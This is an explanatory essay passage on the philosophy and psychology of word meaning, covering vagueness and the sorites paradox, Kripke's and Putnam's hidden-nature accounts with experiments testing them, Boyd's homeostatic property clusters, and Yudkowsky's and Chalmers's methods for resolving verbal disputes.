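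This gap between truth and falsehood fits some of the results for the line-up. More students rejected "he is not tall" (67%) than accepted "he is tall" (46%), as we would expect if some thought neither description applied. But no way of making "tall" precise makes the man both tall and not tall, so simple supervaluation makes "tall and not tall" false. It also makes "neither tall nor not tall" false, because he is always one or the other. Alxatib and Pelletier therefore combine it with a related theory, *subvaluation*, on which a statement is true if it holds on at least one way of making the word precise.

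Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed using supervaluation to measure degrees of membership. The man of 179 centimetres is tall on one of the three ways of making "tall" precise, so he would be tall to degree one third. Hampton accepts that this could work for height but sees a difficulty with fruit. People are more willing to call a tomato a fruit than a pumpkin, so the tomato should count as a fruit on more of the ways of making "fruit" precise. But there is no single scale like height for deciding which of those ways are reasonable, and Hampton thinks we would have to bring back similarity to decide.

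*Epistemicism*, defended by Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, holds that there is a sharp boundary but we cannot know where it is. On this view, some exact number of grains makes the smallest heap, and the second statement in the paradox is false at that number. Bonini and colleagues (1999) surveyed 652 Italian students. In one version, students asked for the lowest height at which it is *true* to call a man tall gave an average answer of 178 centimetres, while others asked for the greatest height at which it is *false* gave an average of 167. Bonini and colleagues suggested that people, like epistemicists, think of "tall" as having a sharp boundary, are unsure where it is, and would rather leave a man undescribed than describe him wrongly.

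Alxatib and Pelletier object that a gap between truth and falsehood would explain the 11 centimetres just as well. They also argue that people who are merely unsure where a boundary lies should often choose "can't tell" and should almost never accept a contradiction. Their own students rarely chose "can't tell" and often accepted a contradiction.

This counts against Bonini and colleagues' account of how people think about tallness. It is weaker evidence against epistemicism as a claim about the word "tall", because speakers can be wrong about their own words, as the people who called 798 odd were. But division settles whether 798 is odd, and nothing similar settles whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. It is hard to see what could set the boundary at one exact height other than how people use the word, and their use does not seem to set one.

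The students' answers therefore do not fit any of the three theories in its simplest form. Égré thinks a combination of open meanings and limited knowledge best explains vagueness in words. In an earlier paper, Égré proposed that people perceive a man's height with some error and compare it with a personal standard, which can shift. This would allow for both uncertainty and disagreement, and a shift in the standard could help explain why someone accepts "tall and not tall".

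The line between clear and borderline cases also seems to be blurred. If there is no exact height at which men become tall, there is presumably no exact height at which they become *borderline* tall either. Supervaluationists can reply that it is vague which minimum heights are reasonable. For example, 180 centimetres is a reasonable minimum and 200 is not, but some heights in between are unclear. The same problem then arises for the borderline cases of "reasonable". Hampton's model also has this problem at its limits L and H, and he accepts that nobody could locate them exactly.

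### Vague edges and empty space

The word "heap" is vague, but heaps are not a cluster. Piles of sand come in every size, and no sparsely filled range of sizes separates heaps from smaller piles. Tall men are not a cluster either. Men's heights bunch around the average, so borderline tall men are common, whereas the edge of a cluster should contain few members. Hampton notes that words like "tall" also have no central example. A taller building is always a better example of a tall building, while an apple can be too big to be a typical apple.

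Vague words can also have definitions. Égré says that the ancient Greeks understood a heap of grain as something like many grains piled up. That definition is reasonable, and it is vague because "many" is vague. So borderline cases, like typicality ratings, do not show that a word lacks a definition.

The vagueness of "heap" is mainly about how many grains are enough, but with a word like "religion", people may also be unsure which features matter and how much, such as whether belief in a god counts for more than shared ritual. Borderline cases of this second kind support the argument that a word has no fixed formula. The students who changed their minds about whether bookends are furniture did not seem to have a settled rule for what counts.

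A cluster can also have no borderline cases, because nothing lies near it. Hampton accepts that if features go together consistently enough, people may be able to define a category that they normally recognise by similarity, and suggests "feathered bipeds" for birds. Among living animals, "bird" comes close to having no borderline cases, since the animals halfway between birds and other groups are extinct. But if we traced a robin's ancestors back far enough, we would reach animals that were not birds, without ever finding a parent that differed much from its offspring. That line of ancestors could be used to construct a sorites paradox.

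## Do hidden natures fix what words such as "water" apply to?

A whale looks like a fish, but many of McCloskey and Glucksberg's students would not call it one. They probably knew that whales breathe air and suckle their young, which a whale's shape does not show. Around 1970 the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam independently argued that hidden facts about things determine what words like "gold", "tiger" and "water" apply to, even if no speaker knows those facts. If they are right, something can have every feature people use to recognise gold and still not be gold.

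### Fool's gold and three-legged tigers

Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks just like gold to an untrained eye. Kripke uses it in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970, as an example of something that has the marks by which people first identified a substance but is not that substance. He says that people had been using "gold" for a certain kind of stuff and discovered that pyrites was a different kind, so they did not change the word's meaning when they excluded pyrites.

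Something can also belong to a kind without having its familiar features. Kripke imagines that gold is really blue and only looks yellow because of an optical illusion caused by the atmosphere around the gold mines. If people discovered the illusion, he thinks, newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Similarly, he thinks that if an optical illusion had made three-legged tigers look four-legged to explorers, people would conclude that tigers have three legs. And if someone found animals that looked exactly like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, those animals would not be tigers. Having most of the usual features is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a tiger, and Kripke concludes that "tiger" is not a cluster concept.

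On Kripke's account, gold is whatever substance the samples people named were made of. He imagines a naming ceremony, which he admits is artificial, where someone declares that gold is the substance exemplified by the items over there, "or at any rate, by almost all of them". The qualification allows for some pyrites in the pile. Chemists later discovered that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. Given this, Kripke holds that nothing made of other atoms could have been gold, even in an imaginary world where it filled the same mines and looked the same.

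This restores one part of the classical view. Having 79 protons is a necessary and sufficient condition for being gold, but speakers don't need to know that to use the word. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons.

### Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam argues against two assumptions that philosophers had usually made together: that knowing what a word means consists of being in a certain state of mind, and that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. Together they imply that two people in exactly the same state of mind must use a word for the same things.

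Putnam asks the reader to imagine Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and seas looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". But it has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

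He then moves the story back to 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have all the same thoughts and feelings about what they call "water". Putnam maintains that Oscar's word already applied only to H2O and his double's only to XYZ. If so, nothing in their minds can explain the difference, and at least one of the two assumptions is false.

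A critic could accept the astronauts' report but argue that "water" may have applied to both liquids in 1750, and took on a narrower meaning once people knew some chemistry. Putnam replies that when someone points to a glass and says "this is water", she means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass, provided that the glass contains what people around her normally call water. A speaker in 1750 might have called a bottle of XYZ water too, but she would have been wrong to think it was the same liquid.

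Putnam supports this with a story about Archimedes. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold in Archimedes's day, but modern chemists can tell it isn't gold. Putnam thinks that if Archimedes had seen the metal separate into two metals when melted, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold. This is plausible, and it suggests that Archimedes used the tests as evidence of what the metal was. However, Archimedes had practical reasons to care about the purity of gold. A villager in 1750 who wanted something to drink may have had no view about whether "water" covered a different liquid that served just as well.

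Oscar's body consists largely of water, so a double made of XYZ could not be an exact copy of him. Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. People on Twin Earth might make their pans from molybdenum and call it "aluminium", and shoppers on the two planets could have the same vague idea of the metal even though their words applied to different metals. In a real-life example, Putnam says that he can't tell elms from beeches and has the same idea of both, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because some people in his community can recognise them. He calls this the *division of linguistic labour*.

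### Can a similarity account exclude XYZ?

If the argument is sound, no similarity threshold will give the right answer. XYZ matches clean water in every feature Oscar could observe, so it resembles the water he remembers as closely as any new glass of water would. A stricter threshold would exclude muddy river water before it excluded XYZ. Changing the weights of the features doesn't help either, because the liquids don't differ in any feature Oscar knows about. Putnam's trees are an even simpler case, since he associates the same features with both words.

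Yudkowsky's thingspace can accommodate Twin Earth because it has a dimension for every characteristic, including those that nobody has noticed. H2O and XYZ differ chemically, so they can form separate clusters, and "water" can name the cluster that Oscar's samples came from. The claim that words name clusters in the world is therefore compatible with Twin Earth, which is an objection to the claim that the features or examples in a speaker's mind determine which things her word applies to.

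But to exclude XYZ this way, a difference in chemical composition has to outweigh similarity in taste, appearance and every everyday use. If one feature can always outweigh all the others, it is in effect a necessary condition, and overall resemblance no longer decides what the word applies to.

Putnam's view also answers Swartz's argument about lemons, which relied on a list of features like colour and taste. Putnam thinks that, in the main sense of the word, a fruit must have the genetic code of a lemon to be a lemon, and that something with all the visible features would not be one if an electron microscope showed it was a machine. He allows looser uses, as when someone asks "did you see the lemon?" about a plastic one.

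Putnam also allows for words with no single hidden nature. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have quite different compositions but a similar texture. If both H2O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth, he says, there would have been two kinds of water. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, have a common cause, while in others the typical cases share only a cluster of symptoms. If the liquids people call water had turned out to have no important hidden properties in common, anything with enough of the surface features would have been water. His theory therefore keeps a cluster account as a fallback for cases like this.

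### Which hidden differences matter?

McGinn's complaint that everything resembles everything in some respect also applies to hidden structure. Two samples of water may differ in their impurities, and no two share every microscopic detail. Putnam says that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in *important* physical properties, and he accepts that importance depends on people's interests. "Water" can mean chemically pure water in one context and the contents of Lake Michigan in another.

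Chemistry does not always supply an obvious choice of hidden nature. Needham (2000) points out that two substances can have the same composition but different melting points and densities. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature, both have the formula C2H6O. A defender of hidden natures can easily accept that the arrangement of the atoms matters as well.

Heavy water is a harder case. Its hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron, and it looks like ordinary water but harms animals if it replaces enough of the water in their bodies. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte imagined a planet with an ocean of it and argued that earlier use of the word "water" had left open whether heavy water counts, so scientists did not *discover* that it is a kind of water. Massimi's *Dwatery ocean* (2012) raises a difficulty for his account. But even if LaPorte is wrong about heavy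 water, pointing at a glass of water doesn't obviously settle whether a difference in neutrons makes a different liquid. Michael Weisberg's *Water is not H2O* questions the broader assumption that everyday kinds match scientific ones. Chemists classify substances in several ways for different purposes, and none of their categories corresponds exactly to the ordinary word "water".

Kripke concedes that "gold" is as vague as the notion of being the same kind of thing, but says this vagueness rarely matters in practice. That reply is reasonable for gold, since an atom either has 79 protons or does not, but it is less convincing for water.

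### Raccoons, skunks and robot cats

Both philosophers rely heavily on what they think people would say about imaginary cases, and psychologists have tested whether people agree. Frank Keil, in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), told children about a raccoon that doctors altered to look and smell like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older children mostly said it was still a raccoon. But children of all ages tended to accept that a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder had become a bird feeder.

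Lance Rips's example of a round object halfway in size between a quarter and a pizza is weaker evidence for hidden natures. People could have called the object a pizza just because they knew that quarters come in one size and pizzas in many.

The raccoon story shows that older children don't go by appearance alone. However, Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, point out that such stories change one individual and leave the rest of the kind as it was. Kripke's and Putnam's most distinctive claims are about discoveries that affect a whole kind. If all cats turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, Putnam thinks we would go on calling them cats and would be right to. The philosopher John Canfield, considering a similar discovery about tigers, accepted that people might go on calling the animals tigers, but thought they could just as well say there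 are no tigers, meaning that the man-eaters of the jungle that Blake wrote about do not exist.

Braisby and colleagues therefore tested discoveries about whole kinds. The theory predicts that people will keep using the word "cat" if they learn that cats are robots, or only that parasites in the fur produce the purring. People did not use words as the theory predicts, and the researchers concluded that people interpret the same word differently in different contexts.

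Defenders of Kripke and Putnam could reply that ordinary speakers are sometimes wrong, as were the people who said 798 was an odd number. That reply works for questions about chemistry. But on Putnam's account, "water" applies to a chemical kind because speakers intend it to apply to whatever is the same liquid as their samples. If they never intend this, or only sometimes do, the theory no longer explains how the word came to apply to H2O.

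### Believing in essences

Psychologists call the tendency to believe in hidden natures *psychological essentialism*. In Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony's 1989 version, people act as if things have an underlying nature that makes them what they are, even if they don't know what that nature is. A child can be sure that something inside a raccoon makes it a raccoon without knowing what that something is.

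This claim is about what people believe, and the belief can be false. Lupyan notes that people also attribute unchangeable essences to races, nationalities and social classes, and that sentences like "boys are good at math" can encourage such beliefs. Evidence that people believe in a hidden nature is therefore not evidence that one exists. A hidden nature can also exist without anyone believing in it, since gold had 79 protons before anyone had beliefs about it.

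Experiments with young children are hard to interpret for a related reason. Lupyan describes a study in which two-and-a-half-year-olds learned that a typical bird lives in a nest. When they saw only pictures, they often thought that a stegosaurus of a similar shape lived in a nest too, but a dodo didn't. When the experimenters labelled the pictures with words like "bird", the children relied more on the category and less on appearance. They may have believed that birds share something beneath the surface, or they may have trusted adults to use the same word for things that are alike in important ways.

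### In one sense water, in another not

Putnam's own example divides people. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each read about a Twin Earth version of water, gold or tigers and chose one of three statements. The first two said simply that the liquid, for example, was or was not water. The third said that there was a sense in which it was water, but ultimately also a sense in which it was "not truly water at all". These were the results for things that had the right appearance but the wrong inner structure:

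| | Is a member | Is not a member | In one sense yes, in another no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tigers | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |

When the Twin Earth version also looked different, between 69% and 81% of people said simply that it was not a member. Appearance therefore made a large difference, though it should have made none if people cared only about inner structure.

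Only a quarter of people gave Putnam's answer about water, but 79% chose a statement implying that XYZ is not water in at least one sense. The third statement may also have attracted people who were unsure and wanted a compromise. Tobia and colleagues checked this by asking another group to rate its two halves separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average rating was 4.7 for the half saying that the thing belonged to the category in one sense, and 4.4 for the half saying that in another sense it didn't. People leaned slightly towards accepting both.

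Tobia and colleagues suggest that words like "water" have two sets of criteria, one for appearance and use and one for inner structure. A chemist who asks for a 12-millilitre sample of water would not want XYZ, while a parent who tells a child not to play in the water would mean XYZ too. Putnam had already allowed that people may call XYZ water if they are using it as water. In a later comment on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, he wrote that he might or might not treat the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours, depending on why he was translating it, although he thought a dictionary should record a difference in meaning. He therefore disagrees with Tobia and colleagues mainly about whether the chemical sense is predominant.

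In *Water Is Not H2O*, a set of four experiments with 159 undergraduates, Malt (1994) asked students how much H2O they thought various real liquids contained. If people call a liquid water because of its H2O, they should think the liquids they call water contain more of it than other liquids do. But according to Tobia and colleagues, the students estimated that tea was 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, so no minimum percentage could count salt water as water and exclude tea. Malt found that a liquid's use, location and source might also matter. This would explain the difference, since tea comes from a kettle and salt water from the sea.

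Tea may be a special case because it has its own name. Someone who asks for tea and gets a cup of "water" would feel misled, even if tea is water with something added. Segal imagines an anthropology lecturer saying that people drink many kinds of impure water, and that in prosperous countries they add impurities such as tea leaves on purpose. That seems a natural thing to say. Malt's students also judged which sentences sounded acceptable, and their answers suggested that "water" has both a strict sense tied to H2O and a broader everyday one. Her results count against the view that people sort liquids by H2O content alone, but they don't show that chemistry is irrelevant to the word.

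### Clusters with a cause

Tigers are a harder case than gold for an account based on hidden natures. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and no other kind of atom does. Biologists have not found anything in tigers' genes that identifies them in this way, and they don't expect to. Genes vary within a species and change over generations, and a tiger with an unusual mutation is still a tiger.

The American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account that includes both the cluster and the hidden cause. He called kinds like species *homeostatic property clusters*, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature steady. In such a kind, some mechanism makes certain features tend to occur together. No single feature is required, and the mechanism can work imperfectly, so the kind can have unusual members and borderline cases. Tigers resemble one another because they interbreed,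 inherit similar genes, develop in similar ways and face similar environmental pressures.

Boyd's account classifies tigers as Kripke wanted without requiring an essence. A three-legged tiger is still a tiger because the same mechanisms produced it, and a reptile that looks like a tiger is not one, because different mechanisms produced its stripes. The account also answers McGinn better than similarity alone can. Only features that the mechanism holds together count, so sharing a colour with a car is irrelevant. Murphy and Medin had said that people use their theories about causes to choose the relevant features, whereas Boyd's claim is about the causes themselves, which people may misunderstand.

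Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen object that members of a species can differ systematically. A caterpillar looks more like the caterpillars of other species than like the butterfly it will become, and a peahen lacks the peacock's long train. Boyd's defenders can include conditional features in the cluster, such as having a long train if male. This seems fair, since the same mechanisms explain both forms, but the species is then no longer simply a group whose members are more similar to one another than to outsiders.

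Ancestry is harder for Boyd's account to handle. Suppose that animals exactly like tigers, down to their genes, had evolved separately on another planet. They would have the same features and kinds of mechanism as tigers, but biologists who classify by descent would not count them as tigers. Boyd could treat shared descent as one of the mechanisms that keep tigers alike. But if descent always overrides resemblance, it is a necessary condition, which makes the account more like Kripke's again.

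Different mechanisms may also group the same animals differently. Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, discusses the bears of Alaska's ABC islands, which descend from female polar bears and male brown bears and can mate with both. Brown bears, polar bears and the island bears all belong to one species if a species is a population that can exchange genes. But if a species is a lineage adapted to a particular way of life, the island bears belong with brown bears and not with polar bears, because they lack polar bears' adaptations to the Arctic. Interbreeding and adaptation are both real mechanisms, so Boyd's account does not by itself determine which grouping is the species. Taylor notes that two surveys each list 32 concepts of a species. Most of these combine or vary a few main ideas.

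The cluster account covers more words on some of these positions than on others. If Kripke and Putnam are right, a cluster of features doesn't determine what "gold", "water" and "tiger" apply to, although it may still describe how people recognise gold, water and tigers. The account would still cover the names of diseases that are only collections of symptoms. On Boyd's view it also covers "tiger", as long as a mechanism keeps the features in the cluster together. Gold is then an extreme case, in which one structure explains nearly all the usual features. If Tobia and colleagues are right, each of the three words has two senses, and the cluster account covers one of them.

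### Pencils and chairs

According to Lupyan, Aristotle thought that natural things have essences but that people define artefacts by their intended functions, so a bed is an object made for sleeping. The children who accepted that a coffee pot had become a bird feeder seem to have thought similarly. Chairs can be made of wood, steel or plastic, and nobody expects to find out what makes them chairs by examining them under a microscope.

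Putnam extends his theory to words for artefacts, using an example from Rogers Albritton in which we discover that pencils are organisms, with nerves and offspring, and that nobody has ever manufactured one. Putnam thinks we could then say that pencils have turned out to be organisms, so "pencil" cannot simply mean an artefact for writing with. He concludes that the word applies to whatever shares the nature of the pencils around us.

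The pencil example is less convincing than the one about fool's gold. Putnam admits that we might instead say that there are no pencils, and that people think they know a vague necessary and sufficient condition for being one. Even if he is right about what we would say, real pencils are not organisms, and the nature they share seems to be little more than their construction and purpose, which everyone already knows. He also says that "chair" involves no division of linguistic labour. Someone who is unsure whether a beanbag is a chair has no expert to ask, as they could ask a chemist about gold.

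The main rival to a cluster account of "chair" is therefore a definition by function. "Made for one person to sit on" is a good start, but it also covers stools, saddles and bicycle seats. Requiring a back and legs excludes most of those, but also excludes hanging chairs and some beanbags. The definition also leaves out a doll's chair, which isn't made for a person. A better definition may exist, but scientists couldn't discover it by examining what chairs are made of, as they did with gold.

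## What are people disagreeing about when they argue over a borderline case?

Two people can agree about the shape, stuffing and use of a beanbag and still argue about whether it is a chair. Neither will learn more about the beanbag by winning. Yudkowsky thinks people in arguments like this are often asking some other question without realising it, and would do better to ask it directly. Some philosophers reply that the word itself can be worth arguing about.

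### Bleggs and rubes

In Yudkowsky's *Disguised Queries*, a new factory worker has to sort objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Susan, the senior sorter, explains that blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent.

Then a purple egg-shaped object arrives. It isn't blue, so it doesn't fit Susan's definition, but it is furred, flexible and opaque, and she has no doubt that it is a blegg. The worker asks why anyone needs to sort the objects. Susan eventually mentions that bleggs contain nuggets of vanadium ore and rubes contain shreds of palladium, both useful in industry.

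About 98% of blue, egg-shaped, furred objects contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. Vanadium looks like the kind of hidden nature that Kripke and Putnam had in mind for gold and water, so perhaps a blegg is any object that contains vanadium, and its colour and fur are only evidence of it. But almost all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, and those with palladium glow as often as the rest.

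Suppose a scanner finds palladium in an object that looks like an ordinary blegg. Whether the worker should treat it as a blegg depends on what she wants to know.

| What she wants to know | Treat it as | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which bin should it go in? | A rube | It contains palladium |
| Will it glow in the dark? | A blegg | Objects that look like this nearly always glow, whatever is inside them |

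Yudkowsky calls "Is it a blegg?" a *disguised query* because it stands in for different questions on different occasions, such as which bin an object belongs in or whether it glows. He says the worker would have no reason to care about the answer if the query didn't stand in for another question.

Someone who thinks a thing's hidden nature determines what it is could consistently call the object a rube that happens to look like a blegg, as pyrite looks like gold. The worker would then need another word for the things that glow, since "rube" would lead her to expect them not to.

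The example also shows why people argue about borderline cases rather than typical ones. An ordinary blegg both contains vanadium and glows, so asking whether it contains vanadium gets the same answer as asking whether it glows, and nobody notices that these are two questions. The answers differ only for an object that has some of the usual features and lacks others.

Yudkowsky's real-life example is the claim that atheism is a religion. He thinks people who make it are trying to say that atheists reason no better than believers, or that atheism is no less likely than religion to lead to violence. A dictionary can't settle either point, because changing the definition of "religion" would not change how any atheist thinks or behaves. Yudkowsky is guessing at people's motives, and some of them may have other questions in mind.

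### Why the question still feels open

Suppose the worker has put the odd object in the rube bin, switched off the light and seen it glow. She has no practical question left, but she may still wonder whether it is *really* a blegg. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky suggests that this feeling of an unanswered question comes from the way the brain handles categories. He uses a comparison of two simple neural networks from another essay, *Neural Categories*. A neural network is a set of units that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. Both networks have one unit for each of five features: colour, shape, texture, glow and contents.

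In the direct network, every unit connects to every other, and the connections between features that often occur together grow stronger. If the units for fur and egg shape are activated, signals pass back and forth until the units for glowing and vanadium become active too. The network predicts both features without a unit for "blegg".

In the hub network, the five units connect only to a sixth unit in the centre, the hub, which represents the category. The units for the features the worker has observed activate the hub, which then activates the units for the features she hasn't checked.

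The hub network is faster, because signals only have to travel in and out of the hub once. The direct network can take a long time to settle, and it can count the same evidence twice. For example, a suspicion that something glows strengthens the suspicion that it contains vanadium, which in turn strengthens the suspicion that it glows. The hub network also needs fewer connections. With 5 features, it needs 5 connections and the direct network needs 10, but with 100 features, it needs 100 and the direct network needs 4,950.

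The hub network is worse at recording exceptions. If red objects never glowed, even when they were like bleggs in every other way, the direct network could store this as a strong negative connection between colour and glow. The hub network doesn't connect the two directly. Yudkowsky thinks this matters little in practice, since people rarely meet an animal halfway between a cat and a dog.

A hub can also let people disagree about an object when they agree on all its features. Suppose one worker's hub adds 1 for each feature typical of bleggs and subtracts 1 for each feature typical of rubes. The odd object has four blegg features and one rube feature, its contents, so it scores 3 and seems to be a blegg. Another worker cares mostly about metal, and her hub counts the contents five times as heavily. Her total is 4 − 5 = −1, so the object seems to her to be a rube. No further test of the object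 could show which of them is right. If both workers had direct networks, all their units would match, because those networks have only the five feature units.

Yudkowsky applies this to the question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. In an argument he once saw, one side said that it makes a sound like any other falling tree, and the other asked how there could be a sound that no one hears. Vibrations in the air and the experience of hearing normally go together, so people have a single category for both, but in the empty forest there are vibrations and no hearing. Someone whose mind worked like the direct network would note those two facts and have no further question, while someone with a hub for "sound" would still feel that there was something to find out about the tree. Yudkowsky thinks people mistake a fact about their own categories for a fact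 about the thing in front of them, and that many did this with Pluto.

This explanation is a conjecture. Yudkowsky says neither network is biologically realistic, and calls it "a fair guess" that the brain is closer to the one with a hub. He cites no experiments, but one of his suggestions would be easy to test. He thinks that if sea-blue bleggs never glowed, people would notice this when they saw twenty sea-blue objects together in the dark, but probably not when the same objects were scattered among a hundred others.

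Medin and Schaffer's experiment with nine cards counts against a hub that only adds up features, because the volunteers found one card easier to classify than another that was more typical of its category. They must have picked up something about how the features combined. The results don't show whether the question "but is it really an A?" would have felt open to the volunteers. Like a hub, an exemplar model produces a verdict about the category as well as a record of the features, so the feeling that the question is open might not depend on a hub.

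A question may also seem to remain because people believe in essences, and so think there is more to discover after they have checked all the visible features. Or they may rely on others for the meaning of a word, and reasonably think there is a right answer they don't know. If belief in essences were the main cause, the question should feel more open for animals than for food or furniture. But people also argue about whether a burrito is a sandwich, and presumably few of them think sandwiches have a hidden essence. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's more general explanation.

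### Banning the word

In 1907, the American philosopher William James described a group of people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel is on a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree, it keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James answered that the man does go round the squirrel if "go round" means being to the north, east, south and west of it in turn. He doesn't if the phrase means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel always faces him.

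Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), uses James's squirrel example to introduce disputes that arise wholly because people disagree about what a word means. James resolved his example by giving two definitions, but people in a verbal dispute often have no definitions to give. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he accepts that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree about every organ in a whale and still disagree about whether to call it a fish, even if neither had an exact definition of "fish".

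A dispute can be verbal even if the word has a correct meaning that one side gets wrong. Suppose epistemicists are right that "tall" has a sharp boundary nobody can know. If two people agree on a man's exact height but argue about whether he is tall, their dispute is still verbal in Chalmers's view.

Yudkowsky's remedy, in *Taboo Your Words*, comes from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to guess a word like "baseball" without saying it or other obvious words such as "bat" and "hit". People in an argument can do something similar:

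1. Stop using the disputed word and its short synonyms, and don't invent a new word to replace it.
2. Describe what you expect to observe, or how the thing works inside.
3. If a word in the new description causes the same trouble, ban that word too.

In one example, a tree falls where nobody can hear it. Albert says that it makes a sound and Barry says that it doesn't. Once they stop using the word "sound", they no longer contradict each other, because Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry says that nobody has the experience of hearing it.

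The ban can also reveal a disagreement hidden by a shared word. Albert and Barry might both call Socrates human, even though one expects him to die if he drinks hemlock and the other doesn't. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that at least half of any group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but that they would describe quite different expectations if they couldn't use the usual words.

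*Illusion of Alignment* (2026) examines hidden disagreements like these, including 116 from real meetings that the participants confirmed. Some people gave the same term different meanings. Others agreed on a goal but had different standards for success, or assumed different limits to a task. People who ban only the words that look ambiguous will probably miss some of these disagreements. The researchers also tested whether language models could find hidden disagreements in conversations. On a measure that combines how many a model finds with how often it is right, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 43.0% when it searched directly and 39.9% when it first picked out ambiguous expressions and checked only those.

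Chalmers's *method of elimination* is similar to Yudkowsky's taboo, but it adds a test for whether the dispute was about the word:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, if they came to agree on this sentence, they should come to agree on the original one too.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

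Languages that are short of words are an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but those disagreements would still be real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only very basic concepts.

The two methods can give different results for moral questions. Yudkowsky asks people to describe observations and mechanisms, but two people could describe an interrogation identically and still disagree about whether it is morally permissible. Chalmers's method would reveal that disagreement because it allows any sentence that avoids the banned word.

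Chalmers also lets people introduce new words, which Yudkowsky forbids. One person may say freedom is the ability to do what one wants, while another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Chalmers would call these "freedom₁" and "freedom₂" and ask what the two people still disagree about. They may disagree about whether people need freedom₂ to be morally responsible, which is a substantive question. If they agree about what each kind of freedom makes possible and how valuable it is, their dispute is only about the word "freedom".

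Someone could still ask which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that she may want to know how people use the word, which surveys and linguists can tell her, but that nothing else about freedom depends on the answer. This reply assumes that the two sides already agree about everything else, which is hard to establish. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that philosophers tend to express themselves carefully, so anyone who dismisses one of their debates as merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof. Chalmers himself says that the same sentence can be at issue in a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another.

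### Is chess a sport?

Suppose Ann says chess is a sport and Ben says it isn't. They agree to continue without using the word "sport" or its near synonyms. Ann says that chess players compete under strict rules and train for years, and Ben says that they win by thinking and hardly move. Each accepts what the other has said. If they have nothing to add, they disagreed only about how to use the word "sport", much as people who argue over whether an unheard falling tree makes a sound disagree about the word "sound", and they can stop.

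They may find that they have something to add. Ann might say that players have to be physically fit to concentrate through a long tournament, and Ben might doubt it. They could look for evidence, for instance by comparing the results of fitter and less fit players. If Ben would call chess a sport once he was convinced, and Ann would stop calling it one if she were wrong, then their disagreement about fitness was part of the original dispute.

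Now suppose that Ann and Ben sit on a committee that gives grants to "sports clubs", and a chess club has applied. They agree about everything chess players do and need, but Ann wants the club to have the money and Ben doesn't. The method of elimination is less helpful here. Chalmers would not treat the disagreement about money as part of the dispute over whether chess is a sport, because the two are connected only through the word "sport", so the dispute is verbal by his method.

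However, he distinguishes verbal disputes from *merely* verbal ones, in which nothing important depends on the word. He says a good deal can depend on the word in laws, contracts and promises, for example, and that a community's attitude to an act may change greatly if people come to count it as "torture" or "terrorism".

Under Yudkowsky's approach, Ann and Ben would ask directly whether chess clubs should get grants. That makes sense if the committee can rewrite its rules. If it can't, they have to decide what counts as a sports club, and banning the word only postpones that decision.

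### Martin Luther King as a criminal

People also fight over words because of the feelings that go with them. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, described what he called the *noncentral fallacy*. Someone commits it by putting an atypical thing into a category whose typical members provoke a strong feeling, and then expecting everyone to feel the same way about it.

In Alexander's main example, someone objects to a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did break a law against protesting, so he fits the bare definition of the word. But people dislike typical criminals, such as muggers, for being greedy and preying on the innocent, and King was not like that. Alexander thinks it is a mistake to give the obvious reply, that King was not a criminal, because the argument is then about the word instead of the statue, and King's defender will lose it.

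The factory worker would make the same kind of mistake if she scanned an object, found palladium and still expected vanadium because it was a blegg. Before the scan, the label was good evidence. Similarly, if all we knew about a man was that he was a criminal, we could reasonably expect him to have some of the usual features. But we know much more than that about King, so the label adds nothing.

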